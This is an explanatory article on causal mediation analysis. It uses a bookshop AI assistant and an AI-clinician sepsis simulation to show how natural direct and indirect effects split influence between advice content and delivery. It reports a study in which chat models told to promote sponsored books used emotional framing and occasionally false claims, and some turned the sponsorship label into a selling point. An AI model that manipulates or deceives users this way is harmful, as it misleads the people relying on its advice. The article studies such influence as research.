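# Natural direct and indirect effects: dividing the influence of AI advice between its content and its delivery

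## What is being divided when AI advice changes a choice?

When advice from an AI system changes what a person chooses, some of the change may come from the claims in the advice, and some from how those claims are worded, labelled or placed on a screen. Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that deals with this kind of question. It splits an effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which covers every other route. Psychologists and epidemiologists have long used it to study questions such as whether a training programme works mainly by getting students to do more homework. The best-known formal way to make the split uses the natural direct and indirect effects, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001.

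Suppose an online bookshop has an AI assistant that the owner can run in two settings. In the neutral setting, the assistant describes books that match the user's request. In the promoting setting, one book carries a "top pick" badge, and the assistant is more likely to warn the user against rival books. The outcome is whether the user picks the promoted book. If more people pick it in the promoting setting, the owner, a rival publisher and a consumer regulator may want to know how much of the increase came from the badge and how much from the warnings.

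*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a real experiment close to this one. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. One group used a chat assistant that placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of that group chose a sponsored book. A second group used the same interface, but its model was instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books, and 61.2% chose one. Neither group saw a badge, so the gap comes from what the model wrote. This makes the experiment simpler than the bookshop, where the badge and the warnings arrive together.

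### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Each user has two potential outcomes: the choice they would make in the neutral setting, Y(0), and in the promoting setting, Y(1). The effect of the setting on that user is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this effect, because each user experiences only one setting. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, illustrate the problem with eight imaginary students and a college preparation course. The course changes individual scores by −1 to +5 points, and by 1.625 on average. But a researcher would see only four scores with the course and four without, and the averages of those two groups differ by 2.25.

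Randomization avoids this problem for groups, though not for individuals. If each user's setting is chosen by coin toss, the two groups differ only by chance in everything that came before the toss, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow (eight students are far too few). The difference between the groups' averages then estimates the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over the population. In the book experiment, telling the model to persuade had a total effect of 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 percentage points.

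A causal diagram adds the routes. It has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. The simplest diagram for the bookshop has two routes:

- setting → warning → choice
- setting → choice

The warning is a mediator because the setting changes it and it affects the choice. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a user already leans towards a rival book. That user asks more about the rival, which gives the assistant more chances to warn against it, but the user is also harder to persuade to choose the promoted book. The user's prior preference confounds the relationship between the warning and the choice, so simply comparing warned and unwarned users would understate the warnings' effect.

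Randomization determines which setting each user meets, but not which users hear a warning once the conversation has begun. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. The models chose their persuasive strategies in response to each conversation, so some feature of a conversation may have both prompted more warnings and made the user easier to persuade. Randomization therefore supports the 34.4-point result much more strongly than any claim about which sentences produced it.

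### Content, framing and delivery

Content, framing and delivery are better terms for dividing the effect of AI advice than "what the advice says" and "how it is presented," which are too loose. Content is the claims, reasons and recommendations that the advice states, such as the claim that a rival book is badly translated. Framing is the order, emphasis, tone and wording used to present those claims. Delivery is what surrounds the words, such as a source label, a position on the page, a default option, or the use of a chat window instead of a static page.

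The book experiment contains examples of each. Placing the sponsored books at the front of the carousel was delivery. The persuading models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others, which is mostly framing. They also occasionally made outright false claims, which are content. Many sentences fall in between. A "dampening" remark about a rival, for example, may state a fact, set a tone, or do both, so it is hard to decide where to draw the line within a text.

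The two-route diagram cannot separate content, framing and delivery. If content is the mediator, the direct effect includes both framing and delivery, so a large direct effect could come from the badge or from the assistant's gushing language. If the whole reply is the mediator, the indirect effect combines content and framing. The mediator in the bookshop diagram is narrower still, because it records only whether the assistant warned against rivals. The direct effect then includes the badge and anything else the promoting setting does to the text, such as adding a false claim about the promoted book. In mediation analysis, "direct" means only that an effect does not pass through the mediator chosen for measurement.

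Companies that sell advertising in chatbots already rely on a version of this distinction. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In its Romanian notice *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* ("Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026), the company promised that ads "do not influence the answers" and would always be labeled and visually separate from the answer. This commits the company to keeping promotion in the delivery and out of the content. The commitment covers many conversations, since ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, with ads available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

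NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that the label is of little use to someone worried about the answer, because ordinary users cannot audit whether a company has tilted a response towards one product. The objection is fair, but it shows only that users cannot check the commitment, not that OpenAI has broken it. In September 2026 the company started testing a newer format, "Sponsored Agents", which, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, lets a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent that a business sponsors. This format makes the boundary harder to maintain, because the promotion can affect the agent's claims themselves.

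### Why the size of each route matters

For some decisions the total effect is enough. A regulator choosing only between allowing and forbidding the promoting setting needs to know how many choices it shifts, but not by which route. Dividing the effect becomes useful when a remedy would block one route and leave the other open.

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses hiring discrimination to show why it is useful to separate direct and indirect effects. Gender may affect hiring directly, through employers' prejudice, or indirectly, through unequal access to education and job qualifications. Gender-blind hiring would address the direct effect, while educational reform would address the indirect one. Both are costly, so a policymaker would like to know beforehand which, if successful, would close more of the hiring gap.

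Remedies for commercial AI advice can be divided similarly. A "Sponsored" label changes the delivery, while a ban on false claims changes the content. Changing the interface, for example from chat back to a list of search results, alters delivery too, but it also removes most of the text in which an assistant could argue for anything. If the badge accounts for most of the effect in the bookshop, a ban on false warnings will leave most of that effect in place, however well the regulator enforces it.

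The book experiment gives a rough idea of what each remedy might achieve, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. When users saw a conventional search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% of those who used the chat assistant with neutral descriptions. That difference could easily be due to chance. The chat interface itself seems to have added little, at least when the model was not instructed to sell.

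When Salvi and colleagues warned participants in advance and marked the promoted books as "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, 5.7 points fewer than without the disclosure. The difference is not statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise, so a modest benefit is quite possible. The comparison also assumes that the two samples were alike, because the researchers collected data from the unlabelled group in January 2026 and from the labelled group in February.

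The experiment tested two of the three remedies, but not a ban on false claims. Fabrication appeared only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. A difference that small can hardly explain more than a small share of the 34-point effect, even if each false claim was very persuasive. Most of the effect would have remained under a ban, because the models could still warn, praise and personalize without inventing anything.

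A remedy aimed at one route may also affect another. The label was part of the delivery, but in the labelled condition some models began to use the sponsorship as an argument for a book, presenting it as a mark of quality or relevance. This happened only occasionally and the rest of their behaviour hardly changed, but a forecast that treats the routes as separate would miss it. Where a regulator can test the remedy itself on real users, that trial is better evidence than any division, so the division matters most for remedies that nobody has tried yet.

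The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on advanced AI for governments, finds limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and mixed evidence for every proposed countermeasure. According to the report, experts often separate rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that a person can knowingly endorse, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness, but they disagree about where one ends and the other starts. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between content and delivery. Dividing an effect between content and delivery cannot settle the experts' dispute, because content such as a false warning may well be manipulative, and a feature of delivery such as an honest label helps the user to judge.

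### The older method: comparing coefficients

Researchers divided effects into parts long before anyone defined those parts as comparisons of potential outcomes. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis, in which a researcher assigns a number to each arrow in a diagram, multiplies the numbers along each route, and adds the products. In 1986, the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a similar method that spread through the social sciences.

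In an invented example for the bookshop, regressing the choice on the setting alone gives a coefficient of 0.30, so the promoting setting is associated with 30 more picks per hundred users. Adding the mediator to the regression, which compares users who heard the same warnings, lowers the coefficient on the setting to 0.18. Under the recipe, 0.18 is the direct effect and the remaining 0.12 is the effect that passed through the warnings. The multiplication method gives the same answer. If the promoting setting raises the frequency of warnings by 0.60, and a warning raises picks by 0.20 with the setting held fixed, the indirect effect is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The two calculations always agree in linear regressions on the same data.

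The method fails when the routes interact, because the mediator's effect then depends on the setting and no single coefficient can describe it. In an example from Pearl, students may or may not join a training programme, and may or may not do more than three hours of homework a week. The extra homework raises the pass rate from 20% to 30% without the programme, and from 40% to 80% with it. A regression with only one coefficient for homework will give some blend of the 10-point and 40-point effects. A badge and a warning could easily interact in the same way. "Avoid the other book" may sound more credible next to a "top pick" badge, or it may sound more like a sales pitch.

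The recipe also assumes that no variable left out of the regression affects both the warnings and the choice. Charles Judd and Kenny discussed this problem in 1981, but the better-known 1986 article left it out, and according to Pearl, most researchers in psychology and the social sciences went on to ignore it.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which researchers work. In the older approach, researchers start with equations and define the direct and indirect effects as coefficients, or products of coefficients, so the effects have no meaning apart from the equations. If the equations are wrong, it is unclear what the numbers were supposed to measure. In the causal approach, researchers first define each effect as a difference between potential outcomes, without reference to a model. They then work out whether they could learn that difference from data, and under what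 assumptions, and choose a regression only at the end. Researchers have been slow to adopt this approach. In Nguyen and colleagues' continuing review of mediation studies published in leading psychology and psychiatry journals between 2013 and 2018, fewer than 4% had used it.

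## How do natural direct and indirect effects divide the change?

The total effect compares the same people's outcomes under the two settings. Defining a direct or indirect effect requires a third outcome between those two, and there is more than one to choose from.

Some invented numbers for the bookshop make the candidates easier to compare. Let X be the setting, with 0 for neutral and 1 for promoting. Let M be 1 if the assistant warns the user against a rival book and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if the user picks the promoted book. Suppose the promoting setting does only two things: it adds the "top pick" badge, and it raises the share of users who hear a warning from 20% to 80%. Suppose also that every user has the same chance of picking the promoted book in a given situation:

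| | No warning (M = 0) | Warning (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no badge (X = 0) | 20% | 35% |
| Promoting, badge (X = 1) | 30% | 65% |

In the neutral setting, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 35 = 23% of users pick the promoted book. In the promoting setting, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 65 = 58% do, so the total effect is 35 percentage points. The example gives all users the same chances, so prior preference does not confound the effects as it does in real conversations. We can therefore define the effects first and cover the conditions for estimating them later.

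### Two ways to hold the mediator still

A direct effect is the change in the choice when the setting changes and the mediator does not. The simplest way to keep the mediator from changing is to fix it at one value for everybody. This gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Here Y(x, m) is the choice a user would make under setting x with the mediator set to m. The bookshop has two controlled direct effects. If the assistant warned no one, the badge would raise picks from 20% to 30%, so CDE(0) is 10 points. If it warned everyone, the badge would raise them from 35% to 65%, so CDE(1) is 30 points.

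Pearl's alternative, which appeared in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), fixes the mediator at a value that can differ from person to person. Each person keeps the value that they would have had under the reference setting. The result is the natural direct effect:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

The new term, Y(1, M(0)), is the choice a user would make with the badge present but with the assistant warning that user only if it would have done so in the neutral setting. (Pearl's paper uses Z for the mediator, M.)

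Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. If the patient starts the drug but aspirin stays at zero, the amount taken off the drug, nothing improves, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor instead fixes the aspirin at some dose above zero, the drug works, and the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

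Pearl calls the controlled effect "prescriptive" and the natural effect "descriptive". A doctor who plans to prescribe a set dose of aspirin with the drug needs the controlled effect. The natural effect depends on how much aspirin patients take on their own, which this doctor does not need to know. The natural effect also fits some legal questions better. In a discrimination case, an American appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" means this employee's actual qualifications, not a standard level the court picks for all applicants.

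The natural effect is hard to measure because it depends on each user's own value of the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that Y(1, M(0)) does not correspond to any experiment on the setting and the mediator. To learn M(0) for a particular user, a researcher has to put that user in the neutral setting, and then it is too late to see what the same user would have done in the promoting setting.

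Nguyen and colleagues treat Y(1, M(0)) as the outcome in an imaginary "in-between" world. Bo, one of the eight students in their example, would score 4 for college readiness without the preparation course and 9 with it. If Bo took the course but kept the low self-awareness Bo would have had without it, the score would be 7. The direct effect for Bo is therefore 3 points, and the other 2 points come through self-awareness. Averaging these differences over the population gives the average natural effects.

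In the bookshop, 80% of users would hear no warning in the neutral setting, and for them the badge adds 10 points. For the 20% who would hear one, the badge adds 30 points. The natural direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points.

### The indirect effect

Researchers can block the route through the mediator by holding the mediator fixed. They cannot block the direct route this way, because no variable lies on the arrow from setting to choice. This had been a serious obstacle. In a book published only a year earlier, Pearl had treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning beyond the observation that direct and total effects can differ.

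Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect is not a reliable way to find the indirect effect. In the bookshop, the remainder is 25 points or 5, depending on which controlled effect one subtracts. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, object to the method for a more basic reason. A controlled direct effect can vary with the value of M even if the setting has no influence on M. Suppose the promoting setting added the badge but left warnings at 20%. The total effect would be 14 points, and none of it would pass through the warnings. Yet subtracting CDE(0) would leave an "indirect effect" of 4 points, and subtracting CDE(1) would leave one of −16.

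Pearl's solution was to leave the setting alone and move the mediator:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

For the patient, this means withholding the drug but giving as much aspirin as the patient would have taken while on the drug. For the bookshop, it means leaving out the badge but warning every user the promoting assistant would have warned. Picks would rise from 23% to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 35 = 32%, so the natural indirect effect is 9 points.

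### Switching off a route

Pearl argues that these effects are useful, even though nobody can assign M(0) or M(1) to a person who is in the other setting, because some policies stop one variable from influencing another without fixing the value of either. For example, a drug company that wants to remove a headache side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work without it. The natural direct effect predicts how much of the drug's effect would remain, because it removes only the drug's influence on headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would be the wrong calculation, since people also get headaches for other reasons and would still take aspirin for them.

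Switching off the direct route leaves the natural indirect effect. In the hiring example, making applications gender-blind would leave only the gap that comes through qualifications. Pearl suggests that a policymaker could use the natural indirect effect to predict that gap from data collected before the change.

If a regulator let the bookshop's owner keep the badge but required the assistant to warn each user only when the neutral version would have, picks would fall from 58% to 37%. That is still 14 points above the neutral version's 23%, and this difference is the natural direct effect. If the regulator instead removed the badge and left the warnings as they were, picks would fall to 32%. The remaining 9-point difference from the neutral version is the natural indirect effect.

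Banning all warnings is a different policy, because it also stops the warnings that the neutral assistant gives. Under that ban, the badge's effect would be 10 points, which is a controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect is therefore the wrong quantity for forecasting the result of a complete ban, though in this example the error from using it is small.

These forecasts also assume that switching off one route leaves the other unchanged. This may not hold with a language model, as the disclosure label in the book experiment showed.

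### Pure and total versions

Before Pearl defined these effects, Robins and Greenland (1992) had separated direct effects from effects that pass through an intermediate variable in their epidemiology paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. According to Robins and colleagues, the paper described the direct effect as the exposure's effect on the outcome when its effect on the mediator is "blocked", which is close to Pearl's idea of switching off a route.

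The 1992 article also showed that randomizing only the exposure cannot separate the two kinds of effect without special assumptions. According to Pearl, this result discouraged researchers so much that they neglected natural effects for nine years, until the 2001 paper gave conditions under which data could identify them.

Robins and Greenland's terminology is still useful because it distinguishes two versions of each effect. A "pure" effect is the result of changing one part while the other stays at its reference value. A "total" effect, in their sense, is the result of changing the same part after the other has changed.

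| Effect | Definition | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | 37 − 23 = 14 points |
| Total direct | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0, M(1))] | 58 − 32 = 26 points |
| Pure indirect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | 32 − 23 = 9 points |
| Total indirect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | 58 − 37 = 21 points |

Pearl's NDE and NIE, as defined above, are the two pure effects. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the older labels because "total direct effect" is too easy to confuse with "total effect". They are right about that risk, but the older labels make clear which version a paper has estimated.

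### Why the parts need not add up

It would be convenient if the total effect were always the sum of Pearl's NDE and NIE. To see what holds instead, start with the total effect, then add and subtract the in-between outcome E[Y(1, M(0))]:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

TE = {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]} + {E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]}

The first pair of braces contains the natural direct effect of moving from neutral to promoting. The second contains the total indirect effect. Pearl writes this part as a change in the opposite direction. Suppose the shop starts in the promoting setting, keeps the badge, and returns each user's warnings to what they would have been in the neutral setting. The indirect effect of that reverse change is NIE(1→0) = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(1)], which is the content of the second braces with its sign flipped. Therefore:

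TE = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0)

In the bookshop, this is 14 − (−21) = 35 points. If we use E[Y(0, M(1))] as the in-between outcome instead, we get TE = NIE(0→1) − NDE(1→0), which is 9 − (−26) = 35 points.

Pearl concedes that the minus signs look strange. They disappear in a linear model without interaction. Suppose the setting raises the mediator by *a*, each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by *c*, and the setting directly raises the outcome by *b*. Then the NDE is *b* and the NIE is *ac*. The reverse change exactly undoes the forward one, so NIE(1→0) is −*ac*, and subtracting it gives TE = *b* + *ac*. If the coefficients describe real causal effects, the older regression recipe gives the same division.

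The symmetry fails when the badge and the mediator interact. Suppose the mediator's effect on the outcome is *c* without the badge and *c* + *d* with it. Adding the extra warnings without the badge then raises the outcome by *ac*, but removing them with the badge present lowers it by *a*(*c* + *d*). The sum of NDE and NIE therefore differs from the total effect by *ad*.

In the bookshop, a warning adds 15 points without the badge and 35 points with it, so *d* is 20 points. The promoting setting raises the frequency of warnings by 0.6, so *ad* is 12 points. The NDE of 14 and the NIE of 9 add up to 23 points, which is 12 less than the total change of 35.

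### Sixty per cent or twenty-six

The share of the bookshop effect due to content, which here means the warnings, depends on the order in which we imagine the changes.

If the badge is added first, picks rise from 23% to 37%, and the extra warnings then raise them to 58%. Delivery accounts for 14 points and content for 21, which is 60% of the total rise. If the extra warnings are added first, picks rise from 23% to 32%, and the badge then raises them to 58%. Delivery accounts for 26 points and content for 9, which is 26% of the total rise.

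Both calculations are correct, and they use the same users and the same chances. They differ by the 12 points that appear only when the badge and the extra warnings occur together, because whichever change comes second is credited with those points. "The share due to content" therefore has no single value here. A larger experiment would not settle it, because the question itself is ambiguous and would remain so even if the researcher knew every user's potential outcomes.

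The gap can be as large as the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither has any effect on the disease without the other. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the drug works. Depending on the order, the proteins account for all of the cure or none of it.

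Pearl's training programme for students is a milder case. It raises the share of students who do extra homework from 40% to 75%, and the pass rate by 46 points. In the 2014 article, Pearl gives the two answers different names. If the programme stopped encouraging homework but was otherwise unchanged, 14 of the 46 points would be lost, so about 30% of the effect is "owed to" homework. If students did the extra homework without the programme, their pass rate would rise by only 3.5 points, so homework by itself "explains" less than 8% of the effect.

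Likewise, in the bookshop, the promoting setting would lose 21 points without the extra warnings, while the extra warnings would achieve 9 points without the badge. The 21-point figure is relevant to an owner who already uses the badge and is considering toning down the assistant, and the 9-point figure to a rival shop without the badge that is considering copying the warnings.

Published papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Didelez and colleagues define it as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is 21 points in the bookshop. Pearl's definition gives 9. In the 2014 article, Pearl objects that subtraction makes the parts add up by definition, and that the resulting indirect effect does not describe the same direction of change as the direct effect. The objection has some force, but the subtracted version is still useful because it measures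 how much would be lost if the mediator stopped responding. Readers need each paper to state which version it reports.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the order. Researchers who take a direct effect for granted and want to know whether the mediator adds anything should put the direct effect first, which gives content 21 points in the bookshop. Those who take the mediated effect for granted and want to know whether the exposure also works in some other way should put the indirect effect first, which gives content 9 points. Researchers with neither focus should report both orders.

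The rule is reasonable for a scientist with one clear question. But the parties to a dispute over AI advice are likely to have different questions and an interest in the answer. A company accused of slanting what its assistant says could truthfully report that content accounts for 26% of the effect, while its critics could truthfully report 60%. Publishing the results for both orders would prevent either side from presenting its choice of order as a finding.

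The two orders agree when the setting and the mediator do not interact. Didelez and colleagues note that the natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect at every value of the mediator, but they consider this lack of interaction unlikely in many practical applications. A badge and a warning that both promote the same book seem likely to interact.

### Reporting the interaction separately

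A researcher can also avoid choosing an order by leaving the interaction as an item of its own. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a decomposition that does this with four parts. Taking "no warning" as the baseline, the bookshop's 35 points divide as follows:

- **Controlled direct effect, 10 points.** This is what the badge adds when nobody hears a warning.
- **Reference interaction, 4 points.** The badge adds 20 points more for users who hear a warning, and 20% of users would hear one even in the neutral setting (0.2 × 20).
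- **Mediated interaction, 12 points.** The same 20-point bonus applies to the additional 60% of users who hear a warning because of the promoting setting (0.6 × 20).
- **Pure indirect effect, 9 points.** The additional warnings would add this much without the badge (0.6 × 15).

Both earlier answers follow from these four numbers. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction add up to the natural direct effect of 14 points. Counting the mediated interaction as content gives 9 + 12 = 21 points for content, and counting it as delivery gives 14 + 12 = 26 points for delivery.

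The four-way version is still less common than the two-way split, even in work that recognizes its value. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) shows how to obtain averages of VanderWeele's four parts in survey experiments where people choose between options whose features vary at random, but it concentrates on the usual direct and indirect effects.

The four parts involve one arbitrary choice, the baseline value of the mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives formulas for the parts at any baseline, and only the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction depend on it. If the bookshop's baseline were "warning" instead of "no warning", the controlled direct effect would be 30 points and the reference interaction −16. Their sum would still be 14, and the other two parts would not change.

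For the bookshop, reporting three numbers avoids having to choose an order or a baseline. The badge adds 14 points with the warnings unchanged, the extra warnings add 9 points without the badge, and another 12 points appear only when both are present. These are 40%, 26% and 34% of the total effect.

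## What does "through the human" mean when the human makes the choice?

In the bookshop example, the mediator was whether the assistant gave a warning. People often ask more loosely how much of an AI system's effect went "through the human". When the outcome is the user's own choice, the answer is always "all of it", because a badge or a warning can affect a purchase only by influencing the user. The question is informative only when someone specifies which variable carries the effect. Within a conversation, that variable could be the text of the advice, the user's beliefs or the user's trust in the assistant. If the outcome comes later, such as a patient's recovery, it could also be the decisions people make after the advice.

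### Text, belief and trust

The assistant's text affects what the user believes, which in turn affects which book the user picks. Choosing a different step in this chain as the mediator changes what "direct" means, even if the experiment stays the same.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of users in the neutral setting come to believe that the promoted book suits them best, and 70% do in the promoting setting. In the neutral setting, 71% of users with this belief pick the book, and 11% of the others do. Both figures are 5 points higher in the promoting setting, perhaps because a few people click on anything with a badge. The share of users who pick the book is then 0.2 × 71 + 0.8 × 11 = 23% in the neutral setting and 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 16 = 58% in the promoting one, as before. If nothing else affects both belief and choice, the natural indirect effect through belief is 0.5 × 60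 = 30 points, and the natural direct effect is 5 points.

With the warnings as the mediator, the natural direct effect in the same shop was 14 points. When belief is the mediator instead, much of the badge's effect counts as indirect, because a badge can convince people that a book is good. Content and delivery can both change belief, so a finding that 30 of the 35 points passed through belief would show that most of the affected users were convinced rather than merely clicking on a badge, but it would not show whether content or delivery had convinced them. Separating the two requires a mediator that is in the text.

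Trust is harder to classify. A promoting assistant may gain trust by sounding well informed, or lose it by sounding like a salesman. If the setting changes the user's trust and that trust changes the choice, trust is a mediator, and some mediation studies measure it with a questionnaire. The trust a user had before the conversation is not a mediator, because the setting did not produce it, but it may still make every warning more or less effective.

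### When the outcome lies beyond the choice

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system and a clinician who treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI suggests a treatment, and the clinician either lets it stand or overrides it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died. The total counterfactual effect is how much the patient's chances would have improved in that same case if the AI had suggested treatment E.

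A large total effect does not prove that the AI chose the wrong treatment. E might have been better for this patient, or, if the AI had suggested E, the clinician might have rejected it and chosen a third treatment that would have saved the patient.

With only one round of treatment, a natural indirect effect separates the two possibilities. The clinician responds as if the AI had suggested E, but the patient gets C unless the clinician overrides. Any improvement must then come from the clinician's response.

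This is harder over several rounds, because the AI and the clinician react to each other and to the patient's changing condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it doesn't work to freeze the AI's later suggestions and cut the link between its first suggestion and the patient's next condition. Suppose a clinician ignores the suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. Treatment E could have changed when the patient became critical, and therefore when the clinician stepped in. With the link cut, the first suggestion can't affect the patient's next condition, so the measured effect through this clinician is always zero. But if the link is restored, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

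### Agent-specific effects

Their solution compares three versions of events:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone acts as they naturally would. The analyst notes what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI suggests C, and everyone again acts naturally. The analyst notes the AI's later suggestions.
3. The AI suggests C and repeats its later suggestions from version 2, while the clinician repeats the actions from version 1.

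The clinician-specific effect is the difference in the probability of a given outcome between versions 3 and 2. If H stands for the clinician's actions and A for the AI's later suggestions, then

ASE = P[Y(C, H(E), A(C)) = y] − P[Y(C) = y]

This has the same form as Pearl's natural indirect effect, except that the mediator is a whole series of decisions by one party. The definition works for any group of decision-makers, including the AI, so an analyst can also ask how much of a clinician's effect passes through the AI's later suggestions. In an investigation after the fact, version 2 is what happened, and the analyst conditions on the full record of the case. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the resulting quantity the counterfactual agent-specific effect.

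### Why data alone cannot supply the answer

The third version of events cannot take place. In it, the patient receives C, but the clinician acts as they would have if the same patient had received E and the illness had taken a different course. To calculate the outcome, an analyst has to know how the patient's condition would have developed under both treatments, but can observe only one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are not identifiable whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action. This means two causal models can have the same diagram and fit the same observations perfectly, but give different values for the effect. Experiments that assign the actions at random would not show which value is correct.

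Suppose 60 of every 100 similar patients survive under C, and 80 survive under E. These rates don't determine how many of the 40 who die under C would have survived under E. E might save 20 of them and harm nobody, or it might save all 40 and kill 20 patients who would have survived under C. The share saved could therefore be anything from half to all.

An assumption called noise monotonicity settles such questions. Each variable in the model depends on its causes and on a random term that represents luck and everything unmeasured. Noise monotonicity means that the variable's possible values have a fixed ranking and that, for any given values of its causes, a higher random term never produces a lower-ranked value. In the example, the patients' order by luck is the same under C and E. Anyone lucky enough to survive under C would also survive under E, so E saves exactly half of the 40. If the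 random terms are also assumed to be independent, the counterfactual agent-specific effect can be computed from observed data.

The assumption is convenient, but data can neither support nor refute it. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with this property can reproduce any decision process of the kind they study. Many medical treatments would violate the assumption because they help some patients and harm others.

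The analyst also has to supply the rankings, which is difficult for variables with no natural order. For example, it isn't obvious whether antibiotics with ventilation should rank above or below vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In a test with six software agents moving through a small network, where the researchers knew the true model, a wrong ranking could produce large errors, although reversing the correct ranking caused little error.

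### A clinician in a simulation

The researchers also applied the measure to a simulation of sepsis treatment. The simulated patient has four vital signs and a 20% chance of diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepts or replaces it. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

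The clinician is also a program. The researchers trained its treatment policy on the simulator's true probabilities, and trained the AI on slightly altered ones that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective. This gave the clinician a reason to override the AI. A parameter they call trust sets how readily the clinician accepts a recommendation. The AI's behavior cannot change this parameter, which is fixed, so trust is not a mediator in this experiment.

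For each level of trust, the researchers generated 100 failed treatments. They found 9,197 single changes of action that would each have given the patient at least an 80% chance of not dying at that point. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the qualifying changes to the AI's recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the clinician's different response would probably have saved the patient even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same. An investigator who looked only at the total effect might have blamed the recommendation itself.

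The clinician-specific effect shrank as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The older path-specific measure remained positive even then, which the researchers consider a flaw. The pattern was similar under five other randomly chosen rankings, so noise monotonicity seems to have mattered less here than in the network test. The result is therefore more robust within the simulation, but it cannot show how real clinicians respond to AI.

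In this model, a recommendation takes effect unless the clinician steps in. A clinician who trusts the AI completely never steps in, so none of the effect passes through the human. If the model instead recorded each acceptance as the clinician's own decision to give the drug, the entire effect would pass through that same clinician. Neither way of recording acceptance is wrong, but a zero under the first doesn't prove that the AI had no influence over the clinician.

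### Splitting an effect between decisions and the patient's condition

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to divide the total counterfactual effect into two parts. One passes through everyone's later decisions. The other passes through the environment, which in the sepsis case is the patient's condition. Their formula is

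total effect = effect through later decisions − reverse effect through the environment

The minus sign arises for the same reason as in Pearl's formula, TE = NIE(0→1) − NDE(1→0), and the paper presents its result as an extension of Pearl's. The reverse effect is the change in the outcome if the action's influence on the patient's condition is undone while later decisions stay as they would be under the alternative action.

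In the paper's example, the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. Replacing ventilation with vasopressors would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. Of these 82 percentage points, about 37.4 (45.6%) come from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the other 44.6 (54.4%) come from the change in the patient's condition. As in the bookshop example, this split depends on the order of the calculation. The formula changes the later decisions first, so the 54.4% includes any interaction between those decisions and the patient's condition.

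The researchers divide the 45.6% between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Simply adding the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects does not work, because their sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95% across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments.

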